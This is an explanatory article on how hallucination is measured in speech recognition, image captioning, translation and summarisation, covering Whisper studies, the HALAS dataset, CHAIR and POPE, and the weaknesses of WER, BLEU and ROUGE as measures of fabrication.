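Even a low hallucination rate per segment makes at least one hallucination likely in a long interview. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* calculates that at 1% per segment, an interview of 100 segments has only a 37% chance of containing none. For speakers with aphasia the post gives about 15%, but that figure mistakenly uses the p-value of 0.019 as the hallucination rate. The correct rate of 1.7% gives 18%. Both calculations assume that hallucinations are independent. A commenter objected that they probably cluster in noisy recordings, in which case more interviews would be free of them.

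By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable hallucinations. Their conclusion that the problem was then specific to OpenAI was too strong, because a test on segments chosen for Whisper's failures could not find recordings on which only the other systems fail.

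The same problem affects a test in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a retrained version of Whisper. The retrained model produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings from the aphasia study, though it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them.

### A hallucination rate beside WER

Manual review is slow, so Atwany and colleagues gave the job to a language model, GPT-4o mini. The model reads the reference and the recogniser's output and chooses one of three labels: hallucination error, non-hallucination or no error. The prompt includes two examples of each. A more detailed prompt divides the errors into hallucinations, language errors, oscillations and phonetic errors. The hallucination error rate (HER) is then:

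HER = transcripts labelled as hallucinations / all transcripts

The researchers report an agreement of 0.60 between the model and a human annotator, against 0.71 between two humans. They evaluated 20 recognisers on collections that include court hearings, medical consultations, meetings and air traffic control, with 1,000 recordings sampled from each. The results for two of the recognisers show why they wanted a second measure:

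| Recordings | HuBERT WER | HuBERT HER | Whisper large-v3 WER | Whisper large-v3 HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (SLUE-VoxCeleb) | 21.3% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| Home environments (BERSt) | 58.5% | 14.3% | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| US Supreme Court | 30.2% | 20.4% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Medical consultations (Primock57) | 32.2% | 12.0% | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Meetings (AMI) | 44.4% | 29.5% | 23.4% | 10.1% |

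On SLUE-VoxCeleb, Whisper has a lower WER than HuBERT but more than three times as many hallucinations, so a user who chose by WER would pick the recogniser that hallucinates more. One possible reason is that Whisper has a decoder, which writes the transcript one piece at a time and can continue a sentence fluently while relying little on the audio. HuBERT has only an encoder, which analyses the sound.

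Atwany and colleagues found that encoder-only recognisers had some of the lowest ratios of HER to WER, and suggest that these models are less prone to hallucination relative to their overall errors. But a ratio can also be low because WER is high. In the court, medical and meeting recordings, the encoder-only HuBERT had both a higher HER and a higher WER than Whisper.

WER can also be high for reasons unrelated to invention. Whisper's WER on the air traffic recordings was 65.3%, partly because the scoring counted "23" as an error where the reference had "two three".

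The language model has no access to the recording, so HER, like an insertion count, depends on the reference transcript being correct. Das and colleagues use the same name for a different metric, which is a share of words.

### HALAS

For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to the audio to avoid relying on references. The audio came from Earnings-22, a collection of English-language company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. They tested four versions of Whisper, including CrisperWhisper, and three Nvidia recognisers.

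Ten paid annotators marked any part of a transcript that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the recording. This rule tests for fabrication almost directly, because a misheard word normally sounds something like the word it replaces. For example, "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi" would count as a mishearing. The annotators tagged loops differently depending on whether the speaker had said the repeated words at all.

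In *HALAS* (MatBar99, 2026), two annotators labelled each clip independently and a third settled disagreements. Initial agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The task was easier than labelling unfiltered recordings because the annotators excluded clips with no speech, overlapping speakers or mostly foreign speech. They often found mistakes in the references supplied with Earnings-22, and the third annotator corrected them. The data files, published online, contain both the original and the corrected references, so other researchers can measure how many apparent insertions come from transcribers' mistakes.

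The researchers chose the dataset's 3,611 clips for difficulty. They ran all seven recognisers on all 57,390 segments in the collection and calculated the WER between each pair of outputs, treating one as the reference for the other. They then took candidates from the segments with the most disagreement.

| Recogniser | Clips with hallucinations | WER | Hallucinations covered by its ten commonest phrases |
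|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |

All three Nvidia recognisers hallucinated on about a third of the clips, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI's models. WER and hallucination rate again rank the models differently. Canary-1B-Flash has by far the highest WER but hallucinated on fewer clips than Whisper large-v2. It also looped most often, on 3.1% of clips, and a loop can add many wrong words to a single transcript.

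As Barański and colleagues stress, these percentages do not show how often the recognisers hallucinate in normal use. The annotators found errors in 858 of Whisper large-v3's transcripts. If it made none in the segments they did not check, its rate over the whole collection would be about 1.5%, which is a rough minimum.

The rates can be far lower on easier material. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that four recent recognisers hallucinated on 0.014% of recordings in English benchmarks, or about one in 7,000. The rates were 0.3% to 0.4% on recordings that switch between languages. Clip length also matters. The HALAS test set, which contains only clips longer than a second with at least three words, has a hallucination rate of 22.6%, compared with 33.6% for the rest of HALAS.

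Many of the inventions are short and repetitive. On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and its thirty most common made up 75%. "You", "okay", "thank you" and "good" appeared in the lists of all seven recognisers. A stray "okay" adds as much to a count of hallucinated transcripts as the blood-soaked stroller does, although only the stroller could seriously mislead a reader.

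Some invented content barely raises WER. The annotators found hallucinations in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in a sixteen-word reference.

### Detecting fabrications from text measures

Human labels let researchers check how well the older measures detect fabrication. The usual metric is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a measure rates a random transcript containing a fabrication as more suspicious than a random transcript without one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect measure scores 100%.

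Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, calculated the AUC of individual measures for Whisper large-v3 on the HALAS clips:

| Measure | Needs a reference | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | yes | 82.3% |
| Character error rate (WER for letters) | yes | 81.9% |
| Insertion rate | yes | 81.2% |
| WER | yes | 80.6% |
| SeMaScore (similarity of meaning) | yes | 79.7% |
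| Known phrase in the output but not in the reference | yes | 77.6% |
| Characters per second | no | 68.2% |
| Perplexity | no | 66.0% |
| Match between text and sound | no | 60.8% |
| Known phrase in the output | no | 53.8% |
| Share of very common words | no | 50.9% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | no | 50.3% |

The insertion rate seems to be the measure closest to fabrication, but it is barely better than WER. When used to pick the fabricated transcript out of two, it is wrong for almost one pair in five.

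The list of known phrases comes from what Whisper writes when given recordings without speech. Matching against the list works fairly well when a reference shows that nobody said the phrase. Without a reference, it is little better than guessing, because people on earnings calls do say "thank you".

Barański and colleagues ran a similar test on all seven recognisers together. Most measures had AUCs between 70% and 80%. Character error rate and SeMaScore did slightly better than the others, and the best result was 81%. Perplexity and the length ratio reached at most 62%. Their low scores fit the errors the annotators found, since an invented "okay" is fluent and hardly changes the length of a transcript.

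Combining the measures helped a little. Barański and colleagues trained a classifier on seven of them and got an average AUC of 82.9%. When they trained it only on transcripts from the six recognisers it was not being tested on, the AUC was 82.8%, so such a detector can be used on a recogniser whose transcripts were not in its training data.

Jasiński and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain a hallucination, and recall, the share of hallucinated transcripts that the detector flags. Precision shows what share of alarms are false, which an AUC does not. Their best text classifier for Whisper large-v3 had a recall of 74.1% but a precision of 54.4%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 62.8%. Language models prompted to do the same job scored lower. Without measures that need a human reference transcript, the classifier's F1 score fell to 37.7%. This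 is a serious limitation because a recogniser in everyday use has no such transcript to compare with.

### Detecting fabrications from inside the recogniser

Jasiński and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination in the internal states of Whisper's decoder. Each of the decoder's 32 layers produces a list of numbers for every piece of text the decoder writes. These numbers are available while Whisper is running and require no reference transcript.

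Whisper calculates how probable its output is, how repetitive the text is, and how likely the recording is to contain no speech. A classifier trained on these three warning signals had an F1 score of only 23.6%. Whisper's internal states were much more informative. A simple classifier using a single layer reached an AUC of 81% to 82% in the middle of the decoder, around layers 14 to 16, and did markedly worse with the earliest and latest layers.

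The best version used a small neural network to read the states for the whole transcript in sequence. The paper gives its F1 score as 65.5% in one place and 62.1% in another. The lower figure comes from the comparison on the test clips, where the text classifier scored 62.8%. This makes the internal detector about as good as the text classifier, although the researchers say elsewhere in the paper that it is better. The detector still has a considerable advantage because it doesn't need a reference. Its main drawback is that it needs access to the recogniser's internal states, which users of a commercial transcription service often don't have. The researchers have also tested it only on Whisper.

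The two detectors make partly different mistakes, so combining them raised the F1 score to 68.3% and precision to 71.0%, but the combined detector again needs a reference. Precision would be much lower on ordinary recordings, where hallucinations are rarer. The published figures imply that the combined detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean clips. At that rate, if only 1% of recordings contained a hallucination, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

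The length of a hallucination made the biggest difference to whether it was detected. The text classifier, the internal detector and a language model all caught the same 39% of hallucinations, most of which were several words long. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the". An invented "the" looks the same in the text as a spoken one, so finding it requires the audio.

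## Checking captions against what the image shows

An invented object in a caption is easier to find than an invented word in a transcript if someone has already listed what the picture contains. COCO, Microsoft's large collection of everyday photographs, comes with such lists. In 2018, researchers used them to build CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the image. *PruneHal* (2025), a paper on reducing hallucination, calls it the most widely used measure of its kind. CHAIR is simple and needs no judge model, but its scores depend heavily on caption length, and a manual check found that many of its flags were wrong.

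### Why overlap scores miss absent objects

Older caption scores measure overlap with captions that people wrote for the same image. METEOR matches words, CIDEr compares weighted counts of short word sequences, and SPICE matches the objects, attributes and relations that a program extracts from each caption. None of them uses the image. A wrong word lowers the score, but a caption can still score well if enough of its other words are right.

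*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model generated the caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone". Another described her as "sitting on a bench" while she talked, although there was no bench.

| | Without the bench | With the bench |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| METEOR | 0.26 | 0.23 |
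| SPICE | 0.13 | 0.22 |

CIDEr and SPICE both prefer the caption with the invented bench.

Training a model to raise its CIDEr score can therefore make it mention absent objects more often. Rohrbach and colleagues compared two versions of TopDown, a captioner that focuses on different parts of the image as it writes. The ordinary version scored 107.6 on CIDEr, and 8.4% of its captions mentioned an absent object. The version trained on CIDEr scored 117.2, but 13.6% of its captions mentioned an absent object.

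Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, found the same pattern in most of the larger models they tested. For VinVL, CIDEr training raised the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO. On NoCaps, a set of images with many objects that COCO captions do not cover, the share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. One photograph showed a green bin with an orange face on it, and the CIDEr-trained model described "a picture of a dog". OFA improved slightly on COCO, from 8.9% to 8.1%, but got worse on NoCaps.

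### How CHAIR works

The program checks a caption in four steps:

1. It splits the caption into words and makes plurals singular.
2. It looks for 80 kinds of object, which are the ones that COCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. A list of synonyms maps "player" to "person" and "poodle" to "dog". The program treats "hot dog" as one name, so it does not also find a dog.
3. It lists the objects in the image. This list combines the annotators' outlines with every object that the same word search finds in the human captions, of which each image has at least five.
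4. It flags each object that the caption mentions and the combined list lacks.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both the outlines and the human captions, because using either one alone wrongly flagged some objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out many of the objects in a scene.

CHAIR then gives two rates, one per object (i for "instance") and one per caption (s for "sentence"):

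CHAIRi = flagged objects / all listed objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one flagged object / all captions

The caption with the bench mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. It also counts as one hallucinated caption in CHAIRs.

CHAIR counts every object it flags as a hallucination, but in some cases the captioning model has misidentified something that is in the image. In one of the paper's examples, TopDown mistook another animal lying on the ground for a cat. CHAIR flags that cat the same way it would if the image showed only an empty lawn.

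### What CHAIR found in 2018

On COCO's standard test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of a model's captions mentioned an absent object. These are the results for five of the models with ordinary training:

| Model | What it uses from the image | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | One overall summary, repeated at every word | 90.8 | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| FC | One overall summary, at the start only | 95.8 | 15.4% | 11.0% |
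| TopDown | A grid of image regions | 107.6 | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| TopDown-BB | Regions likely to contain objects | 113.7 | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Neural Baby Talk | Objects named by a detector | 105.1 | 7.4% | 5.4% |

Models with better CIDEr scores mostly invented fewer objects, but Neural Baby Talk invented the fewest and ranked third on CIDEr. All the models except Neural Baby Talk did worse on a test with new combinations of objects, where TopDown's CHAIRs rose to 11.3%. Neural Baby Talk had an unfair advantage on that test because its detector's training data included the test images.

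The researchers also compared CHAIR with human ratings. For 500 images, crowd workers rated captions from five models on a scale of 1 to 5, with three workers per image. CIDEr alone correlated with the ratings at 0.282, and adding CHAIR raised the correlation to about 0.32. The gains for METEOR and SPICE were similar. CHAIR therefore adds some information about which captions people prefer. But the workers rated captions as a whole, so the experiment does not show how many of CHAIR's flags were right.

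To find out where the invented objects came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two helper models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, the generated caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

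They then removed parts of TopDown one at a time, which raised its CHAIRs from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. The versions that invented more objects made errors closer to the language model's predictions, and those that invented fewer made errors closer to the image model's. This comparison covers only five versions of one captioner, but other details fit the same explanation. Invented objects came late in the sentence, at about the sixth word of nine on average. The most common was a dining table, often after the word "sitting". One invented object could also lead to another, as when an invented cat led to an invented chair.

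### Caption length

The 2018 captions were short, and Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between length and hallucination. Newer captioners are built on large language models and can write whole paragraphs, which changes both rates. Suppose a photograph contains eight of the listed objects: a man, a dog, a frisbee, a bicycle, a bench, a backpack, a bottle and a car. Three models describe it:

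- Short: "A man and his dog play with a kite."
- Long: "A man throws a frisbee to his dog. A bicycle leans against a bench, and a backpack and a bottle lie on the grass. Behind them are a car, a bird and an umbrella."
- Cautious: "A man with his dog."

| | Short | Long | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed objects mentioned | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Flagged objects | 1 (kite) | 2 (bird, umbrella) | 0 |
| CHAIRi | 33% | 20% | 0% |
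| CHAIRs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recall (share of the eight objects mentioned) | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 36% | 89% | 40% |

The long caption contains twice as many invented objects as the short one but has a lower CHAIRi, because its eight correct objects enlarge the denominator. The two captions count equally under CHAIRs. Over many captions, though, CHAIRs penalises length, because a caption that mentions more objects has more chances to include an invented one.

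The cautious caption gets a perfect score on both rates, although it describes no more of the photograph than the short one. A model can therefore lower both rates by mentioning only the most obvious objects. Measuring recall reveals this, because recall falls when a caption leaves objects out.

Caption length has a large effect on CHAIR scores. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked MiniGPT-4 for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average caption grew from 25 words to 116. CHAIRi rose from 6.7% to 9.2%, and CHAIRs more than tripled, from 9.5% to 31.5%.

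*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) measured the trade-off between hallucination and recall. The researchers modified LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, partly by training it to prefer COCO's human captions to its own hallucinated ones. On 400 images, CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIRi from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the captions shrank from 61 words to 30, and recall fell from 78% to 70%.

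Some of that improvement is probably real. With a limit of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), the modified model's captions averaged 44 words and its CHAIRs was 21.5%. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model's captions averaged 50 words and its CHAIRs was 28.0%. At these similar lengths, the modified model's rate is about a quarter lower. When both models have a 128-token limit, its rate is 58% lower, but the original model's captions are then almost twice as long as the modified model's.

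Another way to adjust for length is to count flagged objects per 100 tokens. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a rate of 1.12 for an unmodified LLaVA-1.5. The rate still partly depends on length, because invented objects tend to appear late in a description. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in 16,000 human-labeled descriptions. Stopping early would therefore lower a model's rate, and so would adding words that name no objects.

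Reporting the number of objects per caption is also useful. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) reports a CHAIRi of 10.4% for InstructBLIP, which mentioned 5.6 objects per caption, and 13.6% for MiniGPT-4, which mentioned 4.4. Both models average about 0.6 objects per caption flagged as invented, but a reader learns more from InstructBLIP's captions.

Several recent papers report coverage. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 alongside CHAIR to separate models that hallucinate less from those that only describe less. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports precision, recall, F1 and average length. F1 alone is not enough, because in the example the caption with the most inventions has the highest F1.

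AMBER is a benchmark of 1,004 images with more varied scenes and fuller object labels than COCO. It reports a version of CHAIRi, the share of responses that contain a hallucination, and a coverage measure called Cover, which *SAVAA* (2026) describes as analogous to recall. *PruneHal* uses AMBER's hallucination measures but leaves out Cover, so readers cannot tell from those scores whether its method reduced invention or just produced less detailed descriptions.

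### Wrong flags and missed inventions

CHAIR searches for words without considering their context. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) describes a manual check of LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 COCO images, which found that more than 55% of the hallucinations CHAIR identified were wrongly labeled. Some captions mentioned an object only as part of a decoration, or stated that it was absent. In other cases, the object was in the image but missing from the human-written captions, which often omit background furniture such as tables.

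*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more examples of CHAIR's errors. If a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR flags "people". It also flags "cat" when the word appears only in a caption's quotation of the text on a shirt. The researchers dropped the word "orange" from their analyses because CHAIR counts the colour as the fruit.

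Halving every CHAIR score would be the wrong correction for this, because CHAIR also misses fabrications. Its list doesn't include mirrors, for example, so it won't flag a caption that adds one to a room. Dai and colleagues used a list of 139 categories for NoCaps, which helps but is still closed. CHAIR also ignores number. If a photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, the second is a fabrication, but CHAIR doesn't flag it because "person" is already on the list for that image. It also can't distinguish a poodle from a chihuahua, because its synonym list counts both as dogs.

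Running CHAIR on human captions can roughly show how much error comes from the labels. Researchers often do this, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models. The test works only if the program builds its list of objects in the image without using the caption being scored. Otherwise every object in that caption counts as present, and the caption automatically gets a perfect score.

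### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues avoided parsing captions by asking the model direct questions. Their test, POPE, uses 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the objects are present and three are absent. Its three versions choose the absent objects differently:

- Random: any listed objects that the image lacks.
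- Popular: the most common objects in the collection that the image lacks.
- Adversarial: absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image.

The natural measure of fabrication is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers "yes." The published figures imply that InstructBLIP's share was 16% in the random version and 45% in the adversarial version. A model that associates forks with plates is much more likely to answer "yes" when asked about a fork if the image shows a plate but no fork.

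However, POPE's main score is F1, which also falls when a model answers "no" about objects that are present. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in two of the versions and still got an F1 of 66.7%. Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% under four captioning prompts. This is weak evidence because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions under the standard wording, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7% under any wording.

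POPE also inherits COCO's labelling errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions with "yes" as the official answer, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong, mostly because annotators had missed something small, such as a person in the background. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and tested 17 models. These are the averages over the three versions for two of them:

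| | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with the original labels | 90.1% (1st) | 89.9% (3rd) |
| F1 with corrected labels | 91.3% (10th) | 94.2% (1st) |
| "Yes" to absent objects, corrected labels | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| "No" to present objects, corrected labels | 1.0% | 4.7% |

With the original labels, the two models look equally good by F1, although InternVL2.5-26B claims to see absent objects more than twice as often (14.4% against 5.7%). Relabelling changed the F1 ranking, but this difference was already present. Anyone using POPE to study fabrication should report the false "yes" rate separately.

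Many models now answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, so POPE is less useful for comparing them. *DASH* (2025) provides a harder set, DASH-B, with images in which several models reported objects that two human labellers confirmed were absent. Error rates on these images, like those on the speech clips that researchers selected for disagreement, do not show how often a model fails in normal use.

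A good POPE score also does not guarantee accurate captions. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images and then asked it whether each object it mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" about 10% of the time. In Li and colleagues' data, MiniGPT-4 failed to confirm 7% of the objects from its own captions. Sun and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answer contradicted its caption, the answer usually agreed better with object detectors. Yes/no tests can therefore underestimate how much a model invents when it writes freely.

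### Attributes and relations

*H-POPE* (2024) extends the same question format to the attributes of objects. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the MME benchmark, which asks about existence, number, position and colour. The denominator is again the number of questions, so the result depends on which properties the evaluator asks about.

Most wrong answers about colour or position are misreadings. A score that combines them with answers about absent objects measures visual accuracy more broadly. Xiao and colleagues report the four MME categories separately, so readers can look at the existence results on their own.

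### Checking without a fixed list

Open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for any object that a user names, remove the need for a fixed list. Sun and colleagues use a language model to extract the objects from a caption and pass them to three such detectors, YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP. They combine the detectors' confidence scores, each between 0 and 1, into a probability p that the object is present:

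log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.73 + 2.67 × YOLO-World + 1.61 × Grounding DINO + 2.27 × TagCLIP

If no detector finds the object, p is about 15%, and if all three detect it with full confidence, p is about 99%. An evaluator can then calculate the fabrication rate as the share of extracted objects with p below a chosen threshold. This covers mirrors, lamps and anything else a detector can recognise, but the detectors' mistakes make the fabrication rate less accurate. The detectors may also share some of the captioner's mistakes, because LLaVA-1.5 processes images with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and TagCLIP is built on CLIP too.

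Automatic labels can also change POPE scores. When Li and colleagues replaced COCO's labels with labels from a program that divides images into objects, MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial version fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. They attribute the drop to the program's finer distinctions between objects.

For long descriptions, evaluators can judge whole statements, which cover actions, settings and relations as well as objects. Some divide the number of sentences that contain an error by the total number of sentences. In the long caption above, only the last of three sentences contains inventions, so the rate is 33%. The rate would be the same with one invented object instead of two, but it would change if the writer split or joined sentences. *SAVAA* therefore also reports hallucinated words, both per image and as a share of all words.

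Human labels for sentences can be reliable. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test for programs that detect caption errors, rechecked 539 labelled sentences and found 97% of the labels correct. The labels also distinguish eight types of error, which helps separate invented objects from wrong attributes.

Other methods split a description into individual claims. Fieback and colleagues describe two of these, FaithScore and UniHD, which use several models to check each claim. The usual rate is the number of unsupported claims divided by the total number of claims. This rate depends on how finely the method divides the text, and the models checking the claims can also misread the image.

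For audio and video, evaluators can replace the list of objects with a list of events. Suppose a recording contains a dog barking and then a door closing, and the caption adds a child laughing. One of the caption's three events is invented, so the per-event rate is 33%. But evaluators cannot detect timing errors with a plain list. If the caption has the door closing before the dog barks, neither event is flagged because both are on the list. A video caption can also place someone in the wrong scene, and that person will still count as present if they appear elsewhere in the video. The hallucination ratio that Ma and colleagues use for audio-visual captions does not solve this problem, because it mainly measures misreading.

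### How recent papers use these measures

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on CHAIR and POPE. *From Pixels to Prompts* notes that no single measure has become standard and that researchers usually report both, along with task-specific tests. *ESC* (2026) describes the usual POPE set of 9,000 questions, 3,000 for each version. The same questions about present objects appear in all three versions, so each wrong "yes" label counts three times in the total.

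A common setup for CHAIR uses 500 random COCO images and a prompt to describe each one in detail, as in *See Only When Needed* (2026). Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, also use 500 images and allow up to 512 tokens. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) uses the same limit but 1,000 images. *VIGOR* (November 2026) reported results for 64 and 512 tokens, and its method helped more at the shorter length.

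These settings can change a score more than the methods under test do, so comparing scores from papers with different token limits would be misleading. In Sandhu and colleagues' experiment, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIRs of 28.0% with a limit of 64 tokens and 51.3% with a limit of 128. Xiao and colleagues report 48.3% for the same model with a limit of 512, and their method lowers it to 40.4%.

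Samples of this size also leave considerable uncertainty. Sandhu and colleagues' 37.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 32.3% to 41.8%. Even when they compared two versions of the model on the same 400 images, the difference in CHAIRs was uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of 2.2% on 500 images, which could easily be chance if their captions vary as much.

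Some researchers now warn readers about individual results. For example, *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 beside CHAIR and marks some CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable. Many of these papers still test LLaVA-1.5, so their hallucination rates are a poor guide to how often the leading models of 2026 invent objects.

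## Checking generated text claim by claim against its source

Translations and summaries can contain invented content of any kind, so evaluators cannot check them against a fixed list of objects. Most evaluators now split the text into claims and check each one against the source. They usually report precision, the share of claims that the source supports, which does not separate misreadings from fabrications. Labeling each claim as supported, misread or fabricated can separate them, but the fabrication rate still depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text and how much of the source the judge sees.

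### Translations detached from their source

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material" in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, describes their method for provoking such translations. A program translates a sentence and continues only if the result is reasonably good. It then inserts one extra token into the source and translates it again. If the new translation shares almost no words with the first, the program counts a hallucination. One system hallucinated on 73% of German test sentences when it took the most likely word at each step, and on 48% when it compared several candidate translations.

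This test measures how easily a translation model breaks, not how often it fabricates content in normal use. It also flags some outputs that contain no fabrication, such as a translation left mostly in the source language.

BLEU, the standard score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a human translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that BLEU can stay the same while hallucinations increase. They trained a small German–English translator on 160,000 sentence pairs, and others with about 21,000 mismatched pairs added. They scored each translator on an ordinary test set and checked its translations of 21 extra sentences by hand.

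| Mismatched pairs added to the training data | BLEU on the ordinary test | Hallucinations on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0% |
| 21,000 sentences, each with its own unrelated translation | 33.75 | 33% |
| 21,000 sentences sharing 21 unrelated translations | 33.26 | 43% |
| 21 sentences, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 34.03 | 76% |

The last result is the least surprising because the test used those 21 sentences. The translators in the other rows had never seen those sentences. One hallucination replaced a sentence about rigorous controls with "blood alone moves the wheel of history". BLEU did not reveal the fault because it summarises a whole test set, and the ordinary test sentences seldom triggered it.

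Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied unprovoked hallucinations. They ran a German–English translation model on about 1.3 million sentences, used several detectors to pick out 3,415 suspicious translations, and had professional translators label them. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations. Because the translators checked only suspicious translations, the 294 hallucinations give only a rough minimum rate of 0.02% for the whole collection.

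The labels separated hallucinations from ordinary errors, such as missing content and mistranslated names. Of the hallucinations, 118 were unrelated to the source, 90 were mostly unrelated and 86 were repetitive. In one mostly unrelated case, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm was translated as a description of a hotel near the train station.

Overlap with a reference was again a poor indicator of fabrication. Earlier researchers had flagged translations that scored below 1% on chrF, which compares short sequences of letters. Guerreiro and colleagues found that this rule flagged two of 1.3 million translations, probably because any two English sentences share some letter sequences. The best detector that needed no reference was the translation model's average log probability per token, a measure of its confidence.

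Hallucination is more common when a translation model had less training data for a language. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested more than 100 translation directions and found rates well above 10% in some of them. They also note that translation models hallucinate much less often than summarisation models, possibly because translation leaves less freedom in what to write.

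### Additions in summaries

Few summaries are entirely unsupported by their source, so a single label for a whole summary gives little information. Maynez and colleagues therefore had annotators mark the words that an article did not support and record whether those words misused information from the article or added new information. Three annotators marked each of 2,500 summaries, which came from four models and from the BBC journalists who wrote the 500 articles. The percentages below count only summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked.

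| Summaries by | ROUGE-1 | Misused material | Added material | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.0 | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | – | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

In their summaries, the models added material missing from the articles three to four times as often as they misused material from them. The journalists added material even more often, because their summaries were the articles' opening sentences and often contained facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. The models learned from such sentences to add material, but more than 90% of their additions were wrong.

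ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-1 counts single words). BertS2S scored eight points higher than PtGen on ROUGE but added material that wasn't in the source articles slightly more often. One summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith wrongly described him as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and mayor of London, yet it scored 45.7, well above BertS2S's average. ROUGE doesn't compare summaries with the source article. When the human summary contains an addition, such as "2016" here, a model that makes the same addition scores higher.

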